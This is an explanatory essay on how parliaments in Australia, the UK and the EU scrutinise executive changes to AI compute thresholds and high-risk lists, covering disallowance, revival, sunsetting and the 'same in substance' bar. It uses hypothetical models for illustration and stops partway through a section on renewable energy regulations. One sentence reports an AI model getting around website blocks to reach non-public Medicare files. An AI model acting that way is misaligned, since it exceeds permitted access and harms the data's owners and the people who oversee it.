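# Parliamentary disallowance and approval of executive updates to AI rules

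## AI laws whose numbers and lists the executive can change

Parliamentary disallowance and approval are two ways a legislature keeps some control over law it does not write itself. In Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union, ministers, officials and regulators make much of the law in force, under powers the legislature has given them. Some AI laws let the executive change a number or list that determines which companies have legal duties. How much control parliament keeps over such a change depends on the procedure attached to the power.

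An Act is a law that a legislature passes after debating the text and voting on amendments. Delegated legislation is law that ministers or regulators make under a power that an Act gives them. Each piece of delegated legislation is an instrument, called a "legislative instrument" in Australia and usually a "statutory instrument" in the UK. Most instruments fill in something that an Act leaves open, such as a fee, a form, a starting date or a technical standard. Others change the wording of an Act, sometimes the same Act that grants the power. Lawyers call a power to change an Act in this way a Henry VIII power, after the king whom Parliament authorised in 1539 to make law by proclamation.

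A parliament can write an AI threshold into the Act, so that only another Act or a Henry VIII power can change it. Or the Act can refer to "the amount that regulations specify" and leave the figure to a minister. This gives the minister much the same control over the figure as a Henry VIII power would, except that there is no figure until the minister makes the first regulations.

### Why legislatures delegate

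The oldest reason for delegating rules to the executive is the amount of detail involved. *The Legislative Process*, a 2018 report by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, says that British statutory instruments averaged between 3,000 and 3,500 a year from the early 1990s to 2015, and that Parliament scrutinised about 1,200 a year. The 2009 instruments filled 11,888 pages. No legislature could debate that much text line by line and still do its other work. Another Lords committee, which examines the policy of instruments, told the inquiry that delegation exists to free parliamentary time for "major matters of public concern".

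Speed is a separate reason, because an Act needs a policy, a draft, a place in the parliamentary timetable and the agreement of each house, and a rule may be needed long before all of those are ready. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model that was researching public spending on medicines got around website blocks and reached non-public files in a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government announced plans for safety duties on AI developers on 10 November but gave no date for a bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). A minister who already held the right power could have made a rule in that time, although making a good one would still have required consultation.

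Legislators also delegate because they lack expertise. Few members of any parliament can judge how much computation makes a model dangerous, while a regulator can hire people who study the question. But a parliament that delegates a subject because it is too technical will probably also struggle to check the regulator's rules. Ruth Fox, who co-wrote a Hansard Society study of delegated legislation, told the Constitution Committee that the House of Commons' procedures were "utterly inadequate", partly because members lacked time and the material was very technical.

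Uncertainty may be the strongest reason to let the executive update AI laws. Legislators who settle a definition this year do not know what systems it will have to cover in three years. Recital 173, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, describes powers meant to let the European Commission adapt the framework "where necessary". These powers cover the list of high-risk AI systems, the conditions under which a system is left off that list, and the threshold for classing a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. In British terms they are Henry VIII powers, because the list and the threshold are part of the Act's own text.

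### Compute thresholds and high-risk lists

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of these operations, and the total is a rough measure of the effort that went into the model. (FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of chip speed.) A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The EU AI Act, for example, sets its threshold for general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations.

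Developers can estimate the total before training starts. For the usual kind of language model, a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which it trains. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token: two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

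Suppose that four companies train the four imaginary models below, and that the law requires outside safety testing of any model above the threshold.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Testing required at 10^25? | Testing required at 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| B | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
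| C | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| D | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

An instrument that replaces "10^25" with "10^26" changes only one digit of the law, but it releases the developers of B and C from testing and leaves D's developer as the only company that must test. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 would instead extend the duty to A's developer also.

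A high-risk list, set out in or under an AI law, contains the uses of AI that carry heavier duties, such as sorting job applications or deciding who may borrow money. If a minister adds the screening of prospective tenants, every company that sells software for it takes on those duties the day the instrument takes effect, however small its model. If the minister deletes an entry, the people the software assesses lose whatever protection the duties gave them. The Commission can also change the conditions for exemption from the EU list, which could move a product out of the high-risk class without any entry being deleted.

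Such a decision depends partly on technical estimates of what a model of a given size can do, how reliably compute indicates this, and how many developers a new figure would cover. These estimates do not settle how much risk the public should bear, how much testing is worth paying for, or whether a smaller company should carry the same burden as its largest rival. The EU threshold is a proxy for a judgement of this kind. The Act defines systemic risk partly by "significant impact" on the EU market and by "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about what is significant.

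There is a reasonable argument that a parliament gains little from debating a settled policy again when the Act states clearly what its number is for, since an update may only keep that policy working as the technology changes. The UK Parliament report makes a similar distinction. The Constitution Committee thought Parliament was unlikely to want to block instruments that make technical provision within a policy it had already agreed, but it worried that ministers also used instruments for significant policy decisions. This distinction is hard to apply to AI thresholds. A tenfold increase could be a correction for better evidence or a concession to industry, and the text of the instrument would be the same in both cases. To tell which it was, a parliament needs the reasons and numbers behind the change, and enough time to read them.

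### Five questions to ask of each procedure

Parliamentary procedures differ in many small ways. To compare them, we can ask five questions about the differences that matter most when the executive changes a threshold or a list.

1. Does the rule take effect before or after scrutiny? Under the UK's affirmative procedure an instrument usually needs a vote of approval in both Houses first. Under the negative procedure, and under Australian disallowance, it can already be in force when members vote against it. Scrutiny in advance costs time. Scrutiny afterwards means that companies may have spent money complying with a rule that then disappears, or may have released a model in a gap that then closes.

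2. Who can block it? A government with a secure majority in the lower house will seldom lose a vote there, so a veto that either house can use alone is worth far more than one that needs both. The right to vote is also worth little to members who cannot get a debate. For negative instruments in the House of Commons, the government controls the time.

3. Can they amend it? With a few exceptions British instruments are open to acceptance or rejection only. A House that thought 10^25 too low and 10^26 too high could not substitute 3 × 10^25. Lord Newby told the Constitution Committee that without some power to amend, the whole process was "a pretty fair charade". David Lidington, a former minister, answered that amendment would blur the line between Acts and instruments, and the committee did not propose it. It looked to ministers to withdraw a faulty instrument and bring back a better one.

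4. What rule applies after a veto? If an instrument has repealed the old threshold and put a new one in its place, the defeat of that instrument may bring the old figure back, which is called revival, or may leave no figure at all. A house that objects to a weak threshold has good reason not to vote it down if the result would be none. It also matters whether the minister can make the same rule again the following week.

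5. What happens if the executive makes no update? Disallowance and approval both need an instrument to work on. A fixed compute threshold does not keep its meaning while ministers leave it alone: as developers spend more on training, more models cross it, and as training methods improve, models of the same ability can slip beneath it. A parliament may therefore hold a strong veto and have no means of getting an out-of-date number changed, unless the Act obliges the executive to review the number or report on it.

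### The United Kingdom and Australia at the end of 2026

Neither country has a general AI statute, so the question for both is how their existing procedures would apply to one.

Britain does not look close to passing an AI law of this kind. The government's programme of 37 bills, announced when the King opened Parliament in May 2026, contained no plans for further AI regulation (Osborne Clarke, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). In the autumn the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought that this overstated English law, under which a developer who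 trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners rather than a ban.

In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for comprehensive legislation, with duties proportionate to each system's risks. In its reply of 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that agreement on international principles should come before a British bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that there was no timetable for a bill. Burnham hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety with the other G20 members at their summit in November 2027. The government does intend to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will bring data centres and managed IT providers within the cyber security rules, according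 to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham accepted that this bill does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

Nevertheless, British ministers already have one new delegated power over AI. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets the Secretary of State make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit certain serious offences. The Secretary of State must report on progress by 31 December 2026 unless draft regulations have reached Parliament by then.

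Australia has changed direction more than once. The government was preparing ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI but shelved them when it published its National AI Plan in December 2025 (Johnson 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). It relied instead on existing laws and voluntary standards. On 15 July 2026 it announced that it would legislate national standards for large data centres and AI training, which it expected to become law early in 2027 (Prime Minister of Australia, *AI in Australia's interests*). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published a consultation paper, *Getting it right*, in September 2026.

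The proposals already set a size threshold for duties, covering data centres of 30 megawatts or more, according to Neely (2026) in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*. Neely, a consultant, describes the programme as a series of obligations, each on its own timetable, with separate draft bills on privacy and on a digital duty of care.

The announcement of 10 November added a plan for frontier AI companies, with a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) listed independent evaluation of models, security controls and rapid notification of incidents among the duties. EconoTimes reported that companies would also have to comply with standards as the government updates them to keep pace with the technology. Someone will have to write those updates and specify which companies they bind, since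 the government has so far described frontier AI companies only as the developers of the most technologically advanced models. If the eventual bill leaves either task to a minister or the regulator, the result will probably be a legislative instrument, and the Australian Parliament's main check will be the power of either house to disallow it.

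## Australia: how either house can disallow an instrument

Most Australian legislative instruments take effect without a vote in Parliament. Either house can then repeal an instrument on its own, for any reason, if it acts within a limited number of sitting days. The Legislation Act 2003 sets out this procedure. It is a general statute covering coin designs, aviation orders and financial rules, and it would also cover an instrument setting an AI threshold, unless Parliament exempted the instrument or wrote a special procedure into the Act that created the power to make it.

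Suppose an Australian AI statute requires outside testing of every model above a compute threshold that the minister sets by legislative instrument. The minister first sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, then raises it to 10^26 two years later in a second instrument. Of the four imaginary models A to D, B and C no longer require testing after the change, and only D still does.

### From registration to a vote

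Before making the instrument, the minister must be satisfied that any appropriate and reasonably practicable consultation has taken place. Under the current text of the *Legislation Act 2003* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2019), however, an instrument remains valid even if no consultation occurs, so a testing company that was not consulted about the 10^26 figure would do better to complain to senators than to a court.

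The minister then lodges the instrument and an explanatory statement for registration on the Federal Register of Legislation, the official online record of national law. The explanatory statement must describe the consultation or explain why there was none. It must also include a statement on human rights, according to a procedural guide from the Parliament of Australia. When an instrument changes a single number, members will probably learn more from the explanatory statement than from the instrument, whose text does not show how many companies gain or lose duties.

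An instrument is unenforceable until it is registered. It comes into force the day after registration unless it specifies another date, and it generally cannot impose liabilities for past conduct. The developers of B and C could therefore stop testing the day after registration, before any member of Parliament had received a copy. Parliament can delay an instrument's start until the time for disallowance has passed, but it has to write that delay into the particular Act.

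Parliament's part begins with tabling, the formal presentation of a document to a house. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, the government's drafting office, must arrange for each house to receive the instrument within six of that house's sitting days after registration. An instrument that misses this deadline lapses. The Parliament of Australia's *Delegated legislation, scrutiny and disallowance*, a chapter of the Senate's procedural manual, reports that departments have missed the deadline in the past, with "serious consequences". The Senate can also have an instrument tabled without waiting for the government. In July 2014, when a minister seemed likely to delay tabling new regulations on financial advice, the Senate used its standing orders to have an Opposition senator table them, and it disallowed them that November.

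After an instrument is tabled in a house, any member of that house has 15 sitting days to give notice of a motion to disallow it, starting with the first sitting day after tabling. The Parliament of Australia's *Senate disallowable instruments list* (2025) shows how many days remain. On 27 November 2025, senators still had all 15 days to challenge a determination on Perth Mint coins tabled the day before, and 14 days to challenge instruments tabled on 25 November.

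During this time a house can also demand to see any document that the instrument incorporates by reference. This could be useful if the instrument changed a compute threshold and referred to a technical standard for counting training operations. Without seeing the standard, members might not know whether failed training runs count towards the total.

After a member gives notice of a disallowance motion, the house has another 15 sitting days to deal with it. If the house votes for disallowance, the instrument ends immediately. If the motion is still unresolved when the time runs out, the instrument also ends, as though the house had voted to disallow it.

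This automatic disallowance prevents the government from defeating a motion by never scheduling time for it, as ministers who control the timetable can do in many parliaments. The government has to bring the motion to a vote and win. Parliament added the rule in 1937, after Maurice Blackburn, a Labor member of the House of Representatives, pointed out how easily a government could avoid a disallowance motion.

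Governments still lose regulations under this rule. In 1992 Senator Parer scheduled a motion to disallow regulations on political broadcasting for whatever day the government tabled its legal advice on them. The government did not table the advice, and the regulations lapsed. In March 2022 other regulations lapsed because the last day for a decision fell on an extra sitting the Senate held to mark a senator's death. The government accepted the result and did not ask for a vote.

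Adding the three limits gives the longest ordinary path from registration to disallowance:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest sitting day after registration |
|---|---|---|
| Tabling | 6 sitting days | 6 |
| Notice of a motion | 15 sitting days after tabling | 21 |
| Resolution of the motion, or automatic disallowance | 15 sitting days after notice | 36 |

The developer of B can therefore stop testing on the second day, but may not know until the thirty-sixth sitting day whether the new threshold will remain in force. Each house counts its own sitting days, and a sitting that runs past midnight still counts as one. The number of months this takes depends on the parliamentary calendar.

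The Senate can act much faster if it wants to. On 24 June 2009 an Opposition senator tabled ministerial directions for the building industry and gave notice of a motion to disallow them, and the Senate passed the motion the next day.

An election can make the process longer than 36 sitting days. If the House is dissolved or a session of Parliament ends while a disallowance motion is pending, the instrument counts as tabled again on the first sitting day afterwards, and both 15-day periods restart. This happened to regulations on extra pay for casual workers that took effect in December 2018. A senator gave notice against them in February 2019, the session ended in April, and the instrument counted as tabled again on 2 July. The Senate rejected the motion on 16 September, so the regulations had been in force for about nine months before employers knew they would stay.

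### Striking out one provision

A house may disallow a whole instrument or only one of its provisions. The Senate's manual treats a provision as any reasonably self-contained part that can be kept or disallowed on its own. The old law did not mention provisions in this way, and in 1986 the government argued that the Senate could not disallow separately numbered export orders without disallowing the whole instrument. The Federal Court later found that the Senate's partial disallowance was effective.

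If the minister's second instrument raised the compute threshold (item 1), added tenant screening to the high-risk list (item 2) and corrected a reporting form (item 3), the Senate could strike out item 1 and leave the others in force. Like a British House, it cannot substitute its own figure. It probably could not delete only the number from the sentence either, since a bare number is hardly a self-contained provision.

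Partial disallowance therefore suits lists better than thresholds. If an instrument adds five high-risk uses as separate items, senators can accept four and reject one. If it changes a single threshold, they can only choose between the new figure and whatever the law provides in its place.

Drafting also affects how much choice senators have. If a minister puts a controversial threshold and several welcome changes in one provision, senators cannot reject the threshold without losing the welcome changes. In 1990 Senator Harradine withdrew a motion against regulations on the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission because he could not separate those he opposed from the rest.

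### What rule applies after disallowance

Under section 45 of the Act, a rule that the disallowed instrument had repealed revives from the moment of disallowance. Parliament introduced revival in 1982, after the Senate's scrutiny committee complained that the law on the point was obscure. Section 45 also covers an Act that an instrument has partly repealed, so the old threshold revives whether it was in an earlier instrument or in the statute itself.

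The result for an AI threshold would depend on how the minister had drafted the change:

| The minister's instrument | What the house disallows | Threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces "10^25" with "10^26" in the existing instrument | The amendment | 10^25 |
| Repeals the existing instrument and sets 10^26 in a new one | The whole new instrument | 10^25 |
| Repeals the existing instrument and sets 10^26 in a new one | Only the provision that sets 10^26 | None |
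| Sets the first threshold under the Act, at 10^26 | The whole instrument | None |

The first result relies on a slightly generous reading of section 45, which revives anything the disallowed instrument "wholly or partly repealed". The Act defines amendment to include omitting part of a provision and substituting another, so removing one number should count as a partial repeal. An amending instrument is normally repealed once its amendments have taken effect, but the Act now keeps it in force until the time for disallowance has passed.

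The third result is the dangerous one, and something very like it arose over Medicare in 2009. The government had made new regulations containing a table of Medicare rebates, the amounts the scheme pays towards treatment, and some senators objected to one item. But the new regulations had repealed the previous ones entirely. Disallowing only that item would have left the repeal in force, so the old rebate would not have returned and the table would have listed no rebate for the item. Disallowing all the new regulations would have revived the old table, but only for a while, because regulations of this kind expired every year.

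The non-government parties tried to fix this with a bill under which the disallowance of any item would revive the item before it. The Senate passed the bill, but the government prevented debate on it in the House of Representatives. The government said it had legal advice that the bill was unconstitutional, but did not publish the advice. The Senate's manual records no later change to the general rule.

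A high-risk list could easily produce the same problem. If the minister replaces the entire list with a new one that leaves out credit scoring, the Senate has no separate item on credit scoring to disallow. To restore the entry, it would have to disallow the whole new list, including any additions it liked. If the minister had instead made the same change through an item deleting credit scoring from the old list, the Senate could restore the entry by disallowing only that item.

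Disallowance is a special kind of repeal. Repeal does not usually change the legality of what people did under the repealed law, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Repeal, Disallowance and Sunsetting*. Suppose that B's developer releases its model untested while the threshold is 10^26, and the Senate disallows the change two months later. The release remains lawful even though the earlier threshold revives. Whether the developer must now test the model depends on the wording of the duty. A duty to test "before release" would not apply, because the model is already on sale, but a duty to test any model "on the market" would apply again.

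The same principle is harsher when a minister lowers the threshold. If the figure falls to 5 × 10^24, A's developer must start testing as soon as the change takes effect. If the change is later disallowed, the developer would not recover the cost of testing, and would not normally be excused for any breach while the rule was in force.

### Why the power matters more in the Senate

The two houses have equal powers of disallowance, but the House of Representatives very rarely uses them because the party or coalition with a majority there forms the government. Blackburn predicted this in 1930, arguing that a motion against a regulation in the House would become a test of confidence in the ministry and that members would vote on party lines. He thought senators were more likely to consider a regulation on its merits, since no ministry depends on the Senate's vote.

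The Parliament of Australia's *Delegated legislation* reports that very few of the hundreds of instruments that reach the House each year receive formal consideration. Notices of disallowance motions almost always come from private members (members who are not ministers). The government then arranges a debate during government business time, mainly because the instrument would lapse if the House never dealt with the motion. In the Senate, a disallowance motion takes precedence over government business on the day set for it.

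Labor won 94 of the 150 House seats at the May 2025 election, but it held only 29 of the 76 Senate seats when the new Senate first met that July. The Liberal and National parties held 27, the Greens 10, One Nation 4, and small parties and independents the other 6. A tied vote defeats a motion, so disallowance needs 39 votes if all 76 senators vote.

On those numbers, Labor and the Greens together could defeat any disallowance motion, because the other senators totalled 37, two short of the number needed to pass one. The Greens and the smaller groups could not pass a motion without substantial support from the Liberals and Nationals. Disallowing an instrument against the government's wishes therefore required votes from both the Greens and the conservative parties.

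These parties could vote together for different reasons. The Greens might think that a 10^26 threshold exempted too many developers, while the Liberals might object that the minister had produced no evidence for it. But both would have to prefer the old rule to the new one. A party that wanted a threshold of 10^27 would gain nothing by voting to bring back 10^25, even if it thought the minister's work was poor.

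In 1996 a newly elected government used its majority in the House of Representatives to disallow regulations that its predecessor had made. If it had repealed them with new regulations, the Senate could have disallowed the repeal. The Senate condemned the tactic, but a new government used it again in 2013. An incoming government could disallow a recent AI threshold in the same way, reviving the previous figure without giving the Senate a chance to block the change.

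### The scrutiny committee

Because no senator can read every instrument, the Senate's Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation examines them first. The committee has existed under various names since 1932, and the House has no equivalent. It has three government and three non-government senators, a government chair, a small staff and an outside legal adviser.

The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation examines the technical quality of instruments, not their policy merits. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists thirteen grounds of review, including whether the instrument is within the power the Act gives, whether the rule-maker consulted the people affected, whether the explanatory material is clear, and whether people can freely obtain any document the instrument incorporates.

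For the threshold of 10^26, the committee might therefore ask the minister to name the companies consulted and explain the outcome. It could also object if the instrument relied on a technical standard that companies had to buy. It would not ask whether 10^26 was a safe number. The committee comes closer to policy when it says that a matter belongs in an Act, for instance because it is a significant element of a regulatory scheme. It might well say this about an AI law that let a minister alone decide which companies to regulate, but its objection would be the same whether the minister chose 10^24 or 10^27.

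The limits on its remit have probably helped the committee last. Its members can agree that a regulation is badly explained without agreeing about the policy, and the Senate has never rejected a committee recommendation to disallow an instrument. The limits also mean that no standing body has the job of advising senators on whether a technical number is right. They must get that advice from a subject committee, outside experts, the companies concerned or the government itself.

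The committee exerts most of its influence by writing to the department or the minister about a problem and asking for an explanation or a correction. If the 15 sitting days for giving notice are about to run out before it has a satisfactory answer, the chair gives a "protective" notice of disallowance. This can extend the Senate's power to disallow the instrument for another 15 sitting days, and the minister then risks losing the instrument automatically.

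The chair usually withdraws the notice once the minister has answered the concern or promised a change. Before the chair withdraws it, any other senator can take it over, even if the deadline for new notices has passed. A senator could therefore use a protective notice about a missing consultation summary to challenge the threshold itself.

In 2024 ministers and agencies gave the committee 93 undertakings, of which 85 were to improve an explanatory statement and seven were to amend or revoke an instrument. By the end of the year they had carried out 65, or about 70 per cent, compared with 48 per cent of the undertakings given in 2023. The improvement followed a new practice of publishing a list of undertakings more than 90 days old.

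When an instrument changes only one number, its explanatory statement may be the only official account of what the number is meant to achieve and how the minister chose it. If the minister promises to add this account later and the committee withdraws its disallowance notice, senators may get the evidence after they have lost the power to act on it.

### How often instruments fall

The number of disallowable instruments rose from 855 in 1985–86 to a peak of 3,004 in 2008–09, then fell to 1,284 in 2021–22. Part of the fall came from a change in aviation rules, after which the regulator no longer routinely reissued foreign airworthiness directives as Australian ones. The scrutiny committee's more recent counts are by its own reporting year:

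| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments examined | 1,885 | 1,500 |
| Of these, open to disallowance | 1,607 | 1,279 |
| Protective notices given by the committee | 14 | 9 |

The committee raised concerns about 348 of the instruments it examined in 2024, or 23 per cent, but its nine protective notices equalled only about 0.7 per cent of the disallowable instruments. The chair withdrew eight of the notices that year and the ninth, on vaping regulations, in 2025.

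These figures exclude motions that other senators and members brought on their own initiative. The Parliament of Australia's *Disallowance Alert 2026* (2026) records both kinds and their outcomes. Since 2014, the Senate has disallowed instruments including the financial advice regulations, a repeal of certain visa classes, increases in family court fees and an amendment to the Murray–Darling Basin's water-sharing plan. These were contested policies, which the Senate could reject without finding any technical fault.

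The disallowance of the proxy advice regulations in February 2022 is a useful comparison for AI rules because it depended partly on evidence about regulating a specialised business. Proxy advisers tell large investors, such as pension funds, how to vote their shares at company meetings. The government's regulations covered the advisers and the funds that used them. Before the disallowance vote, a body in the prime minister's department reviewed the government's regulatory impact statement, which is supposed to identify the problem and compare possible solutions.

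The reviewers found the statement adequate but "not consistent with good practice". It lacked enough evidence that advisers had a conflict of interest with their clients, and it did not clearly show that the new rules would bring a greater net benefit than no change. Professor Pamela Hanrahan, writing for the Australian Institute of Company Directors, thought this assessment may have influenced the Senate's decision. Senators voting on a question about corporate power surely had other reasons as well.

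Even so, the case suggests that senators would need an official review before they could judge a compute threshold. They did not have to become experts in proxy advice, because an official reviewer had already identified the weak points in the government's argument. A similar review of an AI instrument might state how many developers the new threshold would exempt, what testing they would otherwise have done, and why the minister thought that testing unnecessary. Without such a review, senators would have little to weigh against the minister's assurance that the change was technical. If the Senate disallowed the instrument, the minister would generally have to wait six months before making the same rule again.

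### Sunsetting after ten years

Either house can disallow an instrument only when it is new. Sunsetting, the automatic repeal of an instrument after a fixed time, brings older instruments back to the government's attention. Most instruments expire on the first 1 April or 1 October that falls on or after the tenth anniversary of their registration. A threshold registered on 15 March 2028 would expire on 1 April 2038. Amending the figure would not change that date, but replacing the whole instrument would start a new ten-year period.

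Parliament receives a list of expiring instruments about 18 months in advance. Either house can vote to keep an instrument in force for roughly another ten years, and doing so gives the houses no new opportunity to disallow it. The Attorney-General can also postpone the expiry for up to two years in some circumstances.

Sunsetting forces a decision on whether to keep a compute threshold only after ten years, which is a long time to leave one alone. New training methods could make the threshold useless by the third year, and sunsetting would not prompt a review then.

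Sunsetting can also prevent disallowance from reviving the old threshold. Suppose the 10^25 threshold is due to expire on 1 April 2038, the minister replaces it with 10^26 in March, and the Senate disallows the replacement in June. Section 45 does not revive an instrument that would already have expired, so the law would have no threshold, even if senators voted against 10^26 because they wanted more testing.

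## Australia: rules remade after a veto, from court fees to renewable energy

Before 1932, an Australian government could remake a disallowed rule the next day. Parliament introduced the six-month wait after the Scullin government did almost exactly that.

The government had few supporters in the Senate and was using the Transport Workers Act 1928 to regulate waterfront work. On 26 March 1931 Senator Pearce, the Leader of the Opposition in the Senate, tabled its latest regulations on the Senate's order, and the Senate disallowed them. The government promptly remade them. In May the Senate asked the Governor-General, who formally makes regulations on ministers' advice, to refuse any further regulations that were the same in substance. He replied in June that he could not comply, according to the Parliament of Australia's Senate manual.

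The dispute also reached the High Court, Australia's highest court. In *Dignan v Australian Steamships* (1931), three of the five judges held that the March disallowance was effective even though an Opposition senator, rather than a minister, had tabled the regulations. The ruling confirmed the Senate's veto but did not make its effect permanent. Justice Starke, one of the three, pointed out that a government could keep a regulation in force indefinitely despite repeated disallowance.

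The 1932 amendment stopped the government from remaking a disallowed regulation for six months unless the house that had voted against it rescinded its vote.

### Three bars on remaking a rule

The Legislation Act now has three bars on making an instrument that is "the same in substance" as an earlier one. An instrument made in breach of any of them has no effect.

| Section | When the government cannot remake the rule | Who can consent |
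|---|---|---|
| 46 | From registration until seven days after both houses have received the original | Both houses together |
| 47 | While a motion to disallow the original is pending | Nobody, so the motion must end first |
| 48 | For six months after disallowance | The house where a member gave notice of the disallowance motion |

Sections 46 and 47 date from 1988. The Senate's scrutiny committee had noticed that a government could defeat disallowance by repeatedly repealing and remaking an instrument, so that whichever version senators challenged would already have been repealed.

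Section 48 covers single provisions as well as whole instruments, and it applies after an automatic disallowance as well as after a vote. It can also give the Senate a reason to disallow an instrument that the government has already repealed. The Senate did this in 2016 with a direction about the Solicitor-General's legal opinions, so that ministers could not bring it back within six months without the Senate's consent.

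A government can remake disallowed regulations without consent once six months have passed. The Senate disallowed a set of aviation security regulations on 10 September 2009. The government had planned to ask for consent to remake them sooner, but it withdrew the request on 9 March 2010 because the six months were over. It remade the regulations, and the Senate disallowed them again in June 2010.

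### What counts as the same rule

The High Court considered the phrase "the same in substance" in 1943, in a case about wartime regulations on women's employment. The Senate had disallowed the regulations on 16 March, and the government had made new ones on 25 March and 8 April.

Chief Justice Latham saw two possible readings of the bar. It might apply only to a regulation with an identical legal effect, whatever its wording, or to any regulation that produced the same effect "in large measure, though not in all details". He chose the broader reading, because otherwise a government could avoid the bar with a real but immaterial change. For the same reason, he thought a government could not avoid it by adding new material to the old rule. He was not worried that judges might sometimes be too strict, since the house could always consent to the new regulation.

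The narrower reading prevailed 72 years later. In May 2015 the government made a regulation raising family court fees from 1 July, including an increase in one divorce fee from $845 to $1,195. The Senate disallowed the increases on 25 June. On 9 July the government made a new regulation that set the divorce fee at $1,200 and most of the other fees $5 above the disallowed amounts. The explanatory statement described this as reintroducing the increases "with an additional $5 increase".

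Two Opposition members of Parliament and three people seeking divorces challenged the new fees. Justice Dowsett of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed their case in *Perrett v Attorney-General of the Commonwealth of Australia* (2015). He held that section 48 applies only if the new instrument is "in substance or legal effect, identical" to the disallowed one. He thought three of the judges in 1943 had held much the same view, leaving Latham in a minority. He said that where a regulation sets fees, the amount is "at the heart of each measure", so a change to it is not a detail. He also did not want courts drawn into political arguments about whether $5 was a substantial amount.

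The Senate disallowed the new fees on 11 August, after they had been in force for about a month. Two days later, the court upheld them.

In a paper on what the judgment meant for parliamentary scrutiny, Ivan Powell argued that Dowsett had misread the 1943 case. Justice McTiernan, whom Dowsett had counted as supporting his reading, had asked whether the new regulation was "so much like" the old one that it "could be fairly said to be the same law". Powell noted that this is much less strict than requiring an identical effect. He also thought that Dowsett had changed Latham's test from "substantially the same" to "substantially similar", then relied partly on dictionaries to reject it.

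Powell seems right about the 1943 judgments, and a bar that a government can avoid by adding $5 hardly restricts it. But Dowsett did identify a difficulty in applying Latham's test to numbers. A judge must decide how large a change has to be before it matters, and the Act gives no guidance.

### Remaking a compute threshold

The same difficulty would arise with a compute threshold. Suppose the Senate disallows the instrument raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so the old figure applies again. A month later the regulator makes a new instrument with a threshold of 1.1 × 10^26. Only the developer of model D, at 1.2 × 10^26, has to arrange outside testing, as under the disallowed instrument.

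On Latham's reading, the new instrument is probably invalid because it has the same effect on all four companies as the disallowed one. On Dowsett's reading, it is almost certainly valid, because the number is the essential part of a threshold instrument, as the amount is of a fee regulation, and the regulator has changed it by 10 per cent. By comparison, the new divorce fee was only about 0.4 per cent higher than the disallowed one.

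The two readings also give different answers for other figures that the regulator might choose:

| New threshold (FLOP) | Developers who must test | Latham's reading | Dowsett's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | D | Probably barred | Allowed |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | None | Probably barred | Allowed |
| 3 × 10^25 | C and D | Uncertain | Allowed |

A threshold of 1.3 × 10^26 would release B and C, as the disallowed instrument did, and release D as well. Latham's remarks about adding new material suggest that releasing D too would not make the new instrument valid.

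The threshold of 3 × 10^25 is harder to judge. It looks like a compromise because C's developer would still have to test, but the only developer it releases is B's, which the disallowed instrument would also have released. Latham thought the safe way to make a narrower regulation was to get the house's consent, even when the house had objected to the first one for going too far. His reading protects the Senate's veto better than Dowsett's does, but it could delay a reasonable compromise.

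The law remains unsettled. A High Court decision outranks one by a single Federal Court judge, but Dowsett believed he was following the High Court, and the applicants discontinued their appeal in February 2016. The Attorney-General told the Senate's scrutiny committee that *Perrett* was the "current binding judicial authority". The committee replied that it would also consider parliamentary sovereignty when examining such cases. A regulator who chose 1.1 × 10^26 could therefore cite a court decision about a very similar change, and an opponent would have to persuade another judge not to follow it.

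It might also be hard to find an opponent who could sue. Dowsett did not have to decide whether the two members of Parliament had a sufficient interest to bring the case, but he thought they did not. Another applicant, Ting Wei, clearly had one, because the court had charged her the new fee. When a regulator raises a compute threshold, however, the companies most directly affected are those it releases from testing, and they have no reason to complain. Senators or members of the public who want more testing might not be able to bring a case.

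The Senate would respond most reliably by disallowing the new instrument too, as it did with the court fees. But the developers of B and C could release their models untested in the few weeks before the Senate voted again.

### The renewable energy list

A government that remakes a list can change the headings, move entries and narrow some of them, which makes it harder to tell whether the new list is the same rule as the old one. This happened with regulations for the Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA), which Parliament created in 2011 to fund renewable energy technologies. ARENA's Act allows regulations to give the agency additional functions.

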